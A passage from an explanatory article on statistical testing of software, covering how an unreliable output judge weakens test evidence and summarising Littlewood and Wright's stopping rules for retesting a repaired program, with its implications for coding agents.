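The judge of outputs must be reliable too. If it misses a random half of the wrong outputs, a program that fails on 1% of inputs appears to fail on 0.5%, and ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 598 tests instead of 299. If the judge accepts every output of a certain kind, as the generated postconditions often did with "impossible", more tests won't reveal that error. For some tasks, a slow but simple reference program can act as the judge. For others, a direct check is enough, such as confirming that a sorted list is in order and contains the original items.

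Running 299 tests may take less time than one review if each test takes a few milliseconds, but it takes about two days in sequence if each takes ten minutes.

### What to do after a failure

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a case where both requirements seemed to hold. The software had to shut down a nuclear reactor safely, and its target was a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 demands. A simulator produced representative demands, and everyone accepted that the testers could judge each response correctly. Reaching 99% confidence in meeting this target required 4,603 demands without a failure, and the plan was to run 5,000.

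It was difficult to decide what to require after a failure and a repair. Littlewood and Wright object to a proposal to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the same test, because this ignores the evidence from the failure. A developer who keeps repeating a test will also pass it eventually, even without fixing anything. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes the 299-input test about 5% of the time, so it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

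Their alternative counts all the demands and all the failures so far. Starting from the assumption that every failure rate is equally likely, it requires 4,602 demands if there are no failures and 6,635 in total if there is one. The length of the next test then depends on when the failure occurred:

| Demand on which the first failure occurred | Further demands required without a failure |
|---|---|
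| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

The corresponding total for a 1% failure rate and 95% confidence is about 473 tests. The revised program would need another 423 passes if the first failure came on test 50, or another 174 if it came on test 299.

Littlewood and Wright prefer to set the target as a prediction about future use. With the same starting assumption, the probability that the next m inputs all succeed after n passes and no failures is

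(n + 1)/(n + 1 + m).

After 299 passes, the program has a 75% chance of handling its next 100 inputs without a failure, which is much less reassuring than "95% confidence" may sound. When the target is a given chance of handling more than one future input without a failure, the test after a failure is always longer than the original one, however late the failure occurred.

Both calculations assume that the repair doesn't make the program worse. Littlewood and Wright say that a bad repair could increase the failure rate by any amount and that their model leaves this out. This omission is serious for coding agents, given the break rates measured in earlier experiments. A cautious developer would require at least the original 299 passes from every revised version, and more if the previous version failed early.
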